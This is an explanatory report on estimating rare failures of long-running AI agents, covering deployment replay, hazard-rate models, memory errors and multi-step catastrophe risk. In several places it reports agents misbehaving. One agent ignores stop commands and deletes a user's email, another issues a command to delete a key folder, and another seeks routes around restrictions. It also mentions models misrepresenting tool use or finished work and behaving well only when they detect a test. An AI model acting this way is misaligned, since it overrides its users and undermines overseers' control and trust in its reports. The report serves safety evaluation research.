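This reached events several orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did, with about the same amount of generated text. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generated stories were enough to study texts that should occur once in a hundred trillion. Some of the hardest texts were nonsense in which the model repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. Estimates for the rarest texts were still unstable, and some changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the number of steps. Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude.

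The search works because readability is a matter of degree, so the rule can select a slightly harder story over an easier one. Many harms have no such scale. An agent either sends a confidential file or doesn't, so the search can't rank one harmless run above another. Testers would need a graded measure of how close the agent came, such as whether it opened the file or looked up an outside address. If the measure is poor, the search may miss the failure altogether.

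All these methods except pure extrapolation also require someone to produce failures on purpose. This is harmless when the output is text on a test computer, but an agent must not make real payments during such a test. Engineers who test self-driving cars have the same problem, so they use simulators, where they can make dangerous traffic more common and correct for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum cite work of this kind from 2018.

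### Replaying real conversations

Developers can use altered models and searches to estimate how often a model fails in a given situation, but they also need to know which situations will arise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes these situations from real use. OpenAI selects random points in recent conversations with an older model, deletes the reply at that point and everything after it, and has the new model write a reply instead. Another model grades the new replies, and the share it marks as bad is the forecast for how often the new model will reply badly after release. OpenAI then grades real replies in the same way after release to check the forecast.

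OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It registered forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour by GPT-5.4, such as lying about the use of tools. The median error across all the releases was a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater.

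The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports more mixed findings. The team revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the results. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, but the simulation gave the better forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

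The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test system and the real one. Changes in what users asked mattered less. This is encouraging, because a company can improve its test system but has little control over what users ask.

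Models are also less likely to recognise a replay as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. Replay is therefore more likely to expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

### The limits of replay for a fleet

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would still happen over 12,500 times a day.

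If we count each run of the example fleet as one message, we can compare the limit with the fleet's failure budgets:

| Severity | Fleet budget | Compared with 1 in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 3,500 runs | 57 times more frequent |
| Major | 1 in 350,000 runs | 1.75 times rarer |
| Hazardous | 1 in 35 million runs | 175 times rarer |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 3.5 billion runs | 17,500 times rarer |

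Replay can easily check the budget for minor failures and comes close for major ones. OpenAI could lower the limit by replaying more conversations, but it would need roughly 17,500 times as many to reach the budget for catastrophic failures. Williams and colleagues suggest selecting more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and correcting for the selection, which would combine replay with importance sampling. They add that even this would miss failures that arise only when people use a new model in new ways.

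Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the agent's tools read and change things outside the conversation. An unreleased model with access to live systems might do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools. It gave this simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. OpenAI then used about 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents, which ran on GPT-5.4, to simulate the same work with GPT-5.5.

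When GPT-5.4 had to tell real records from simulated ones, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing and up from 11.6% without the extra materials. A stronger model might still notice the difference. The sample was also small for estimating the rates of rare failures. Even if none of the 120,000 records had contained a certain failure, the rule of three would only put its rate below 1 in 40,000, and the example fleet makes 120,000 runs in three hours.

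Outside researchers have no access to such records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could use WildChat instead. Their forecasts, based on about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by roughly a factor of three on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely related to agents, such as misrepresenting finished work, than for the others. For now, only the companies that run agents have suitable data for replaying the agents' work.

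### How far researchers have checked the estimates

Researchers can check an estimate directly only if the failure is common enough to count. For this check, Jones and colleagues had 100,000 queries per topic, Angell and colleagues had 10,000 answers per request, and Pernice and Aranguri had 100,000. Dorman and colleagues had 4.2 million stories from plain sampling, but a rate of one in 4.2 million is still about 800 times the fleet's budget for catastrophes. Estimates of rates as low as that budget would therefore rest on the method's assumptions alone.

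A straight line that closely fits failure rates down to one in 100,000 may not fit lower rates, and no theorem rules this out for Pernice and Aranguri's line. Importance sampling, by contrast, is mathematically valid at any failure rate as long as the altered model produces every kind of failure often enough. But as Schwarzer and Niekum note, building such a model generally requires the knowledge of failures that the test is meant to provide.

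Testers could build several altered models in different ways and compare the estimates. If the estimates disagreed, at least one of the models would probably be missing something. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because all the models might be missing the same kind of failure.

### Estimating failures over long runs

OpenAI regenerates only a single response. For a coding agent, one response can include hundreds of tool calls. A run in the example fleet has only 25 actions, so replay could cover a whole run of an always-on agent. But the agent would start that run with memory written by the older model. If the new model keeps worse notes, or gradually starts acting as if it had permissions nobody gave it, the harm would appear only in later runs. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those results don't settle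 what happens when an agent works from its own notes for weeks.

To include such effects, testers could treat a simulated week as one trial. In the example fleet, this would be 672 runs and 16,800 actions. Testers could still extrapolate in principle. A test of 1,000 different weeks, each repeated 100 times, would take 67 million runs and cost about $6.7 million. Extending the result by a factor of 1,000 would cover a million agent-weeks, or about two years of the fleet's work. But a failure with a probability much below 1 in 100 rarely appears in 100 repetitions. A reasonably safe agent would probably complete every week without a failure, so testers would have no scores to fit a line to.

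Importance sampling has trouble with long trials because the weights multiply. In Angell and colleagues' formula for conversations with several turns, the weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. If the altered model is twice as likely as the original to take each of 25 actions in a run, it is 34 million times as likely to take all 25. In a trial lasting a week, a handful of samples with enormous weights would determine the estimate. Testers could limit this problem by using the altered model for only a few important actions, but they would have to know which actions were important.

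Pernice and Aranguri's method avoids weights. They suggest it could work for any pass-or-fail test, including one with many turns. Testers could let each blended model work through the simulated week and count the weeks that contain a failure. Nobody appears to have checked whether the rates would still follow a straight line over such a long period.

The most promising approach for always-on agents may be to divide a rare failure into less rare stages. Engineers have used one version, subset simulation, for over twenty years to study whether structures will collapse, and *SCARCE* (2026) adapts it to language models. Suppose that in one week out of 1,000 an agent wrongly records that it may approve payments, and that an agent with this record makes a disastrous payment in one later week out of 1,000. Testers simulate 10,000 weeks and save the agent's memory from the ten or so weeks that produce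 the wrong record. They then simulate 1,000 further weeks from each saved copy and see about ten disastrous payments in total. This takes 20,000 simulated weeks, while plain testing would need 10 million to produce the same number of failures.

Always-on agents suit this method because they already save their memory between runs, so testers can copy it and restart from the same point repeatedly. The estimate would still be rough, since it depends on only about ten saved copies, and ten others might behave differently. Testers also have to choose the intermediate stages before they have seen the failure. *SCARCE* tries to learn the stages from data, but its experiments with language models concern attempts to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An agent's path to a bad payment could take weeks and involve many tools, and the data needed to learn its stages might be nearly as rare as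 the failure.

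## Whether the failure rate stays constant as an agent keeps running

The rule of three, applied to hours, assumes that an agent is as likely to fail in an hour of its tenth week as in an hour of its first. Simulating whole weeks of an agent's work is worth the expense only if that risk changes over time.

### Constant, falling and rising hazard rates

The hazard rate at a given age is the failure rate among agents that have reached that age without failing. If it has the same value λ at every age, the share of agents that have not failed by time t follows the exponential curve:

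S(t) = exp(−λt)

Radioactive atoms decay at a constant rate, λ, so an old atom is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one. Half of the atoms will have decayed after a time of 0.693 ÷ λ, called the half-life.

The Weibull curve adds a second number, k, which lets the hazard rate change with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and the hazard rate is proportional to t^(k − 1). When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for electronic parts whose manufacturing defects show up early. When k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for parts that wear out.

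Suppose 1% of agents fail during a test of 100 hours. What this implies for a year of running depends on k:

| Shape | Fail within 100 hours | Fail within a year | Hazard rate after a year, compared with 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.6 (falling) | 1% | 14% | One sixth |
| k = 1 (constant) | 1% | 59% | The same |
| k = 1.5 (rising) | 1% | Nearly 100% | 9 times higher |

If the test included 10,000 agents, about 100 would fail, and the testers could estimate k from the times of those failures. They would still have to assume that the same k applied after the test ended. If the failure were rare, they would probably see none, so they would have no failure times from which to estimate k.

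### A half-life for AI agents

The debate about the hazard rates of agents began with data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people needed for each. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results could be explained by a simple model in which the agent has the same chance of failing for every minute that a person would need.

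If the failure rate is constant, each agent has a half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, this was 59 minutes of human working time. Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The constant-rate model also predicts that Claude should complete 80% of tasks that take 19 minutes. METR's estimate for the same success rate was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

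Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. People did better on long tasks than this would imply. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks. From that, a constant hazard predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but theirs was above 20%.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate. New Weibull fits to METR's data had given every model a shape parameter, k, below 1, which means that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. The value was typically about 0.6 for models and was 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates than older ones, but k had hardly changed.

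For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, lowering k from 1 (a constant hazard) to 0.6 raises its success rate on four-hour tasks from 6% to 20%. It also makes the agent less reliable on short tasks. The agent would complete 99% of tasks that take a person 52 seconds if k were 1, but at 0.6 it reaches 99% only on tasks of about three seconds.

Even the revised curve is uncertain at high reliability. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and predicts that agents can handle tasks 20 times as long at 99% reliability as the Weibull does. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that nobody knows which is right. The data behind both curves come mostly from tasks on which agents fail fairly often, so the curves provide very little evidence about failures as rare as one in a billion actions.

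### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The curve can also fall even if no agent becomes more reliable during any task. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard, and the agent's chance of failing per minute is constant within each task. After an hour, the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, so the average hazard among the remaining tasks has fallen close to the hazard for easy ones.

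The second half of this table goes further and lets the hazard double within every task over the hour:

| Hazard rate per minute | At the start | After 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant within tasks:** easy tasks | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Hard tasks | 5% | 5% |
| Average over unfailed tasks | 2.6% | 0.46% |
| **Doubling within tasks:** easy tasks | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Hard tasks | 5% | 10% |
| Average over unfailed tasks | 2.6% | 0.53% |

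The average falls by about 80% in both cases. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude the agent became more reliable as it worked, even if it was becoming less reliable on every task.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, in a model where tasks differ in difficulty but share the same k, the k fitted to the overall curve is only a lower limit on the k within tasks. A fitted value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks, and more data of the same kind can't settle which is correct.

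Zhao analyzed METR's repeated attempts at the same tasks and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, Zhao found some evidence against a constant or falling hazard, but it depends on several unverified assumptions.

The same effect can mislead an operator who monitors a fleet of agents. If some users set up their agents badly and switch them off after the first serious mistake, the failure rate among the remaining agents will fall month by month. The fleet becomes safer, but an individual agent may not. Each new group of users also brings in more badly configured agents.

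### Zhao's experiments with longer tasks

To interpret METR's curve as a hazard rate within tasks, researchers have to assume that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task with the same steps. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments on simple arithmetic. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and at each step it had to multiply the previous result by one coefficient and add another. A 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem, so the first 24 correct answers were the same in both.

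Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted each version eight times:

| Experiment | Model | Steps requested | Drop in accuracy on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 percentage points |
| Second, more random settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 14.0 |
| Second, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 12.8 |
| Third | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 |
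| Fourth | gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 |

In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The assumption therefore failed for both models, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B, and about half for gpt-oss-20b, came from the longer lists of coefficients. In the third experiment, the longer lists added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read) to the prompt, far less text than researchers usually study when they test how well models handle long inputs.

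Zhao also compared the two halves of the longer problems. If the model were no more likely to fail in the second half than in the first, its chance of getting both halves right would be at least the square of its chance of getting the first half right. In the first experiment, the share of problems with both halves right was about 50 percentage points below that minimum. The model's hazard rate was therefore higher in the second half for at least some problems, and this conclusion doesn't depend on comparing different tasks.

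These results come from two open models doing one kind of arithmetic, without tools or stored memory. They show that the failure rate can rise as a model keeps working and that METR's curve doesn't rule this out, but they don't show that agents in general become less reliable as they work.

### Failing a task and causing harm

None of these studies measured catastrophes per clock hour. METR and Zhao counted unfinished or incorrect tasks, most of which would harm nobody. A completion score also may not reflect serious harm an agent causes while completing its task, such as sending a customer list to the wrong address. A half-life of one hour therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of causing harm within an hour.

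The time scale also differs, because METR measures tasks by the minutes a person would need, and an agent may take much less or more time. An always-on agent also starts new tasks after old ones have failed. Its risk could stay constant from month to month even if its hazard fell during every task, or its risk could rise because of changes between tasks.

### How long running could raise the failure rate

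Engineers have known for decades that some programs become less reliable the longer they run, a problem they call software ageing. Small errors build up in the program's working state, or it gradually uses up a resource such as memory, even though the program itself doesn't change.

The best-known case is a Patriot air-defence battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, which in February 1991 failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second but could not store one tenth exactly, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each count. After eight hours, the clock was off by less than 0.03 seconds, but after 100 hours it was off by about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 metres. The designers had expected crews to move the battery often and run it for only a few hours at a time.

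An always-on agent may not have a faulty clock, but it has other ways to age.

**Stored errors.** Suppose an agent writes a false statement into its memory once in 10,000 runs, and nobody removes it. The statement might be that its user has approved all payments to a certain supplier. An agent in the example fleet makes 96 runs a day, so about 1% of agents have such a record after one day, and 97% do after a year. If only agents with a false record make a certain kind of disastrous payment, the hazard rate for those payments is about 100 times higher after a year than at the end of the first day, although the model hasn't changed. If somebody checked and corrected every agent's memory once a week, the share of agents with a false record would never exceed 6.5%.

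Evidence from shorter tasks suggests that agents carry errors forward. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed attempts by teams of agents. On the larger of their two collections, the error typically appeared 18% of the way through the attempt. In 72% of all 95 failures, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the attempt ended, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. People have not yet checked a sample of the model's tracing.

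An agent may also become more likely to make new errors after the first. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent that eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but only 57.2% after a failed one. Task difficulty could explain part of this gap, as with the apparent fall in METR's data, because agents fail more edits on hard tasks. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's record of earlier steps, and the model's later accuracy dropped. This is better evidence because the researchers chose where to put the errors, so task difficulty can't explain the drop.

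A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's record grows too long, its software replaces the older parts with a summary, which can omit important details. This step is called compaction.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost email in this way in February 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had tried an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble before connecting it to her real one. She told it to suggest what to delete or archive and wait for approval. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Yue explains that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary omitted her instruction. The agent started deleting mail and kept going after she sent several messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to end it.

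Weeks of testing did not reveal the problem because the small inbox never filled the agent's context. The failure depended on the amount of text, which the real inbox supplied all at once. A short test on a full inbox might have exposed the problem. In other always-on agents, text accumulates gradually, so the same failure would appear to result from how long the agent had been running.

OpenAI has seen a related weakness in a model it built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long stretches of work. Training the model specifically to remember them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer, so training can at least partly fix this kind of decline over time.

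An agent's surroundings change even while it is idle. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, list ways an agent can deteriorate even if nobody has changed it: its passwords expire, its documents go out of date, the tools it calls change their format, or its owner leaves the company. The agent may keep producing plausible results throughout. When somebody in the legal department of a large aerospace company asked how anyone would notice if its agent stopped working correctly, nobody could answer.

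Some of these changes reduce the risk of harm, since an agent whose password has expired can do less damage. The danger comes from permissions that should have expired but haven't. Such failures depend on elapsed time, so clock hours are a better unit of exposure than actions. Levy and Berger offer a classification but don't measure how often any of this happens.

Some situations arise only through unattended repetition. In March 2026, OpenAI described a case it found while monitoring its own coding agents. An automated process kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of identical questions, the agent began to send back commands of its own, including one to delete a folder that normally holds login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. Some readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop.

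Whatever the reason, a tester who asked the question ten times would probably have seen ten normal answers, and a person would have stopped asking long before the hundredth time. But in the example fleet, a faulty timer would repeat a question 300 times in about three days. The repetition would matter less for an agent that starts each run with a clean context and only a few stored notes, because its context wouldn't include the earlier questions.

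Persistence can also lead an agent into unfamiliar situations. OpenAI found that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while its long-running model often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behaviour. The company paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions. It reported no serious cases in the first weeks after restoring access.

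The failure rate could also fall over time, because users correct their agents and those corrections stay in memory too. An agent that has paid the same supplier every month for a year may be less likely to pay the wrong one than an agent doing it for the first time. Nobody appears to have published failure rates for always-on agents by age, so it isn't known which effects are stronger.

### A model of error and recovery

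Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how the hazard rate depends on the correction of errors. At every step, the agent is in one of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. Three probabilities govern the movement between them:

- A clean agent becomes contaminated with probability q.
- A contaminated agent recovers with probability r.
- A contaminated agent fails with probability b.

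A clean agent can't fail directly, so the hazard rate starts at zero and rises as contamination spreads. When errors are rare, it levels off at about:

long-run hazard rate ≈ q × b ÷ (r + b)

The fraction b ÷ (r + b) is the chance that an error leads to failure before the agent recovers from it. Without recovery, every error eventually leads to failure.

Wang and colleagues set q to 3% and b to 5%, and compare an agent that never recovers with one that recovers 25% of the time at each step. The table adds what a tester would predict after seeing only the first ten steps and assuming a constant rate:

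| Chance of avoiding failure | No recovery | 25% recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| Over the first 10 steps | 95% | 97% |
| Over 100 steps, predicted from the first 10 | 57% | 72% |
| Over 100 steps, according to the model | 11% | 64% |

The two agents look almost the same after ten steps. After 100 steps, the agent that recovers is nearly six times as likely to have avoided failure. The ten-step test is much more misleading for the agent that doesn't recover, because that agent's errors take an average of 20 steps to cause a failure, and many haven't caused one by the time the test ends.

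The probabilities are only illustrations, and measuring r for real agents is difficult. Someone or something flagged a problem in 31% of the 95 failed attempts, but no response fully removed the error. This doesn't show that r is close to zero, because the sample contains only failures and so leaves out any attempt in which the agents made an error, corrected it and succeeded.

In the model, a month-old error is also as easy to correct as a new one. In practice, old errors may be harder to correct, because the agent has copied them into other notes or acted on them.

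### What restarts can and cannot repair

The standard remedy for software ageing is to restart the program before it fails. Restarting the Patriot's computer would have reset its clock error to zero. A restart can also clear an agent's overlong context, end a loop of repeated questions and free any memory its software has used up.

Restarts help only if the hazard rises with age. Suppose an operator restarts the three kinds of agents from the first table every 100 hours, and each restart resets the agent's age to zero. Each agent then has a 59% chance of failing within a year. Restarts greatly reduce the risk for the agent with a rising hazard, which would otherwise almost certainly fail. They make no difference for the agent with a constant hazard, and they quadruple the risk for the agent with a falling hazard, because it keeps returning to its most dangerous period.

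Always-on agents already restart, in a sense, each time they wake, so any ageing that remains is mostly in their memory, their permissions and the outside world. An ordinary restart changes none of these.

An operator could also restore an older copy of the memory. After reading the records, Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures. In 56, they judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it. Nobody reran the attempts to check these judgments.

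Zhao's arithmetic experiments test this more directly. When the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate fell back to that of a short problem. This required knowing the correct result, however, and an operator who restarts an agent from its own unchecked notes may carry an earlier mistake into the new run.

Restarts can even cause harm. If an agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, it may send the payment again when it resumes. In UndoBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Giving every action a unique reference number lets the receiving system reject a second copy. In another benchmark, this lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

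### Why short tests cannot replace long runs

Testing 10,000 agents for one day takes about as many agent-hours as testing 27 agents for a year, but the two tests provide equal evidence only if the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate rises in the earlier example, where nobody removes false records. Averaged over the first day, about 0.5% of agents have a false record, compared with 72% over the first year. The failure rate in the one-day test would therefore be about 150 times lower than in a year of use.

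The long test is limited because its 27 agents cover few kinds of users and tasks. Testers can get some of the benefits of both long and broad tests by copying the memories of agents that have been working for months, loading them into many test agents and giving those agents new tasks. They can also fill the inboxes, repeat a question a thousand times or withdraw a permission halfway through, but these methods only test for forms of ageing that they have already thought of.

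Operators can only detect unforeseen forms of aging by observing real agents as they age. They would need to record the agent's age with every failure and near miss, and report failures per agent-hour separately for new and old agents. These records can only cover ages that agents have already reached, and in early December 2026 the oldest memory from public use of OpenAI's dots was less than ten weeks old.

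## Multi-step failures when an agent keeps its progress

Some catastrophes happen only if several unlikely things go wrong in order. For example, an agent might save a wrong account number, later mark it as checked, and then pay a large invoice to that account without asking anyone. An always-on agent could make these mistakes weeks apart.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how the risk of such a sequence grows as an agent keeps running. They call each step a milestone. Each occasion on which the agent could pass the next milestone counts as an attempt, even if the agent isn't trying to pass it. A successful attempt brings the catastrophe closer, so failure is the safe outcome.

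The risk depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. Under full reset, the agent starts again from the beginning, while under full retention it keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the failed attempt.

### How the risk grows with running time

Suppose there are k milestones, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent makes B attempts in total.

Under full reset, the agent needs k successes in a row. A given series of k attempts all succeed with probability p^k, and the series can start at any of the first B − k + 1 attempts. When B is much larger than k, this gives:

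chance under full reset ≈ B × p^k

Under full retention, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k ÷ k! ways to choose k attempts out of B, where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. Each choice again has probability p^k, so:

chance under full retention ≈ (B × p)^k ÷ k!

The first formula is accurate when Bp^k is small, and the second when Bp is small.

With three milestones, a success probability of 1 in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the chance of a catastrophe under full reset is 100 ÷ 1 billion, or 1 in 10 million. Under full retention it is 0.1³ ÷ 6, or about 1 in 6,000, nearly 1,700 times as high. Doubling the running time doubles the first risk but multiplies the second by eight.

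An agent that uses checkpoints falls between these extremes. Suppose it saves its progress after the first milestone, and a failure at the second or third sends it back only to that point. The checkpoint divides the task into two segments. As long as the agent is unlikely to complete either one, the risk is about B²p³ ÷ 2, so doubling the running time multiplies the risk by four.

| Attempts | Full reset | Checkpoint after the first milestone | Full retention |
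|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 750 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,700 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 110 | 99.7% |

In the last two rows, Bp is too large for the simple formulas, so the checkpoint and full-retention figures come from a fuller calculation. After 10,000 attempts, an agent with a checkpoint has almost certainly passed the first milestone. From then on, its risk grows roughly in proportion to running time, because the other two milestones behave like a task with full reset.

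Under full retention, the hazard rate rises even though p never changes. With three milestones, it grows with the square of the running time as long as the catastrophe is still unlikely. The build-up of errors in memory is a separate effect, which makes individual mistakes more likely.

Under full retention, the risk from a given number of agent-hours therefore depends on how they are divided among agents. If 10,000 agents with separate memories make 100 attempts each, their operator should expect about 1.7 catastrophes. If 1,000 agents make 1,000 attempts each, the total is still a million attempts, but the expected number is 80. Under full reset, the expected number is about 0.001 in both cases.

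### What survives a failed attempt

Stored memory can let an agent keep its progress from one session to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, by default an agent on the company's service for running agents loses everything it built up when a session ends. A developer can attach a memory store, a set of text files that the agent reads and edits like any others, and those files remain available in later sessions.

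Developers can also choose something in between, such as a read-only store, which the agent can consult but can't save its progress in. Anthropic also keeps old versions of each file for at least 30 days, so a developer can return that part of the agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint by writing an old version back.

When several sessions share one store, progress made in one may count in the others. If ten agents each make 100 attempts with separate memories, the chance that at least one completes the three milestones is about 1 in 600. If they share all their progress, they act like a single agent with 1,000 attempts, and the chance is 8%.

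Clearing an agent's memory doesn't guarantee a full reset, because deleting its notes doesn't withdraw a permission or cancel an order. Ding and colleagues found that the ability to roll back such changes was the rarest of the capabilities they looked for in their survey.

Ding and colleagues add that developers usually judge safety one episode at a time, and consider an agent well behaved if its current instructions are harmless and it has permission for each tool it uses. A multi-step failure could pass that check in every run until the last.

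Regular resets greatly reduce the risk if the operator can clear everything that counts as progress. With three milestones and a small risk, clearing it monthly instead of yearly cuts the annual risk by a factor of 144, because each of the 12 months has 1/1,728 of the risk of an uninterrupted year. But the agent would also lose its useful memories. An operator who doesn't know what survives a failed attempt should assume that all progress does, because in this model keeping progress never lowers the risk.

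### Testing each milestone separately

Testers can study such a sequence one stage at a time, as in subset simulation. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues did this with a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", starting the agent at each milestone as if it had passed the earlier ones. Two Gemini models failed all ten of their unguided attempts at every milestone.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The calculation has three steps:

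1. If the success probability is the same at every milestone, the highest value that leaves at least a 2.5% chance of 40 failures in a row is 8.8%.
2. At that value, four successes in a row have a probability of about 1 in 16,600.
3. Under full reset, the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) ÷ 16,600, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. Under full retention, the exact chance exceeds 1% after only 10 attempts.

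Unequal probabilities don't change either result. A computer-assisted proof raises the limit under full reset from 169 to 185 attempts. Each attempt is at a single milestone, so one try at the whole task can use several.

If an agent in the example fleet made one attempt per run, it would reach 10 attempts in two and a half hours and 169 in about 42 hours. An operator who relied on the 169-attempt figure when the agent kept its progress would have almost no protection, because after that many attempts under full retention, an agent with a success probability of 8.8% would have a more than 99.9% chance of having completed the task.

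More testing also helps much less if the agent keeps its progress:

| Failed attempts observed at each of four milestones | Attempts covered under full reset | Attempts covered under full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

A fourfold increase in testing covers about 220 times as many attempts in deployment under full reset, but fewer than four times as many under full retention. To cover a million attempts with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completion, testers would have to see about 1,200 failed attempts under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

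We can apply the same method to the example fleet, whose budget is one catastrophe in ten years, or 1 in 100,000 per agent-year. Suppose the only possible catastrophe requires three milestones, each agent makes one attempt per run, and its operator clears all progress once a year:

| | Full reset after each failed attempt | Full retention within the year |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable success probability per attempt | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 900,000 |
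| Failed attempts needed in the test, at 95% confidence | 4,550 | 2.7 million |

At ten cents per attempt, even the full-retention test would cost about $270,000, compared with about a billion dollars for the failure-free test of whole runs. But the full-retention test would cover only one sequence of steps, and the saving depends on assumptions that may not hold.

### Assumptions that may fail for always-on agents

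The calculation assumes that the agent has to pass the milestones in a fixed order and has no other route to the same result. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the milestone method on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They estimated each agent's success rate from separate tests of the milestones and compared the estimate with the results of 100 attempts at the whole task.

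Højmark and colleagues found that nine of the ten true success rates fell within the method's predicted range when an attempt counted as successful only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in order. Only three did when any attempt with the right final answer counted, and the method then consistently underestimated how often agents succeeded. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks whose steps depended on one another, so they expect larger errors on more complex work.

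This assumption is doubtful for an always-on agent with many tools and months of changing circumstances. If there are two routes to the same catastrophe, testing one does not measure the risk from the other. The risk also depends on whether the steps must happen in order. If the agent could attempt all three steps in every run and complete them in any order, the risk under full retention would be about (Bp)³, six times the risk when it can attempt only the next step in each run.

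The calculation also assumes that an attempt in deployment is no more likely to succeed than one in the test, whatever the agent has done before. The test can't show whether this is true. Both formulas contain p^k, so they magnify any error in p. If each of three steps is twice as likely to succeed in deployment as in the test, the catastrophe is eight times as likely as calculated.

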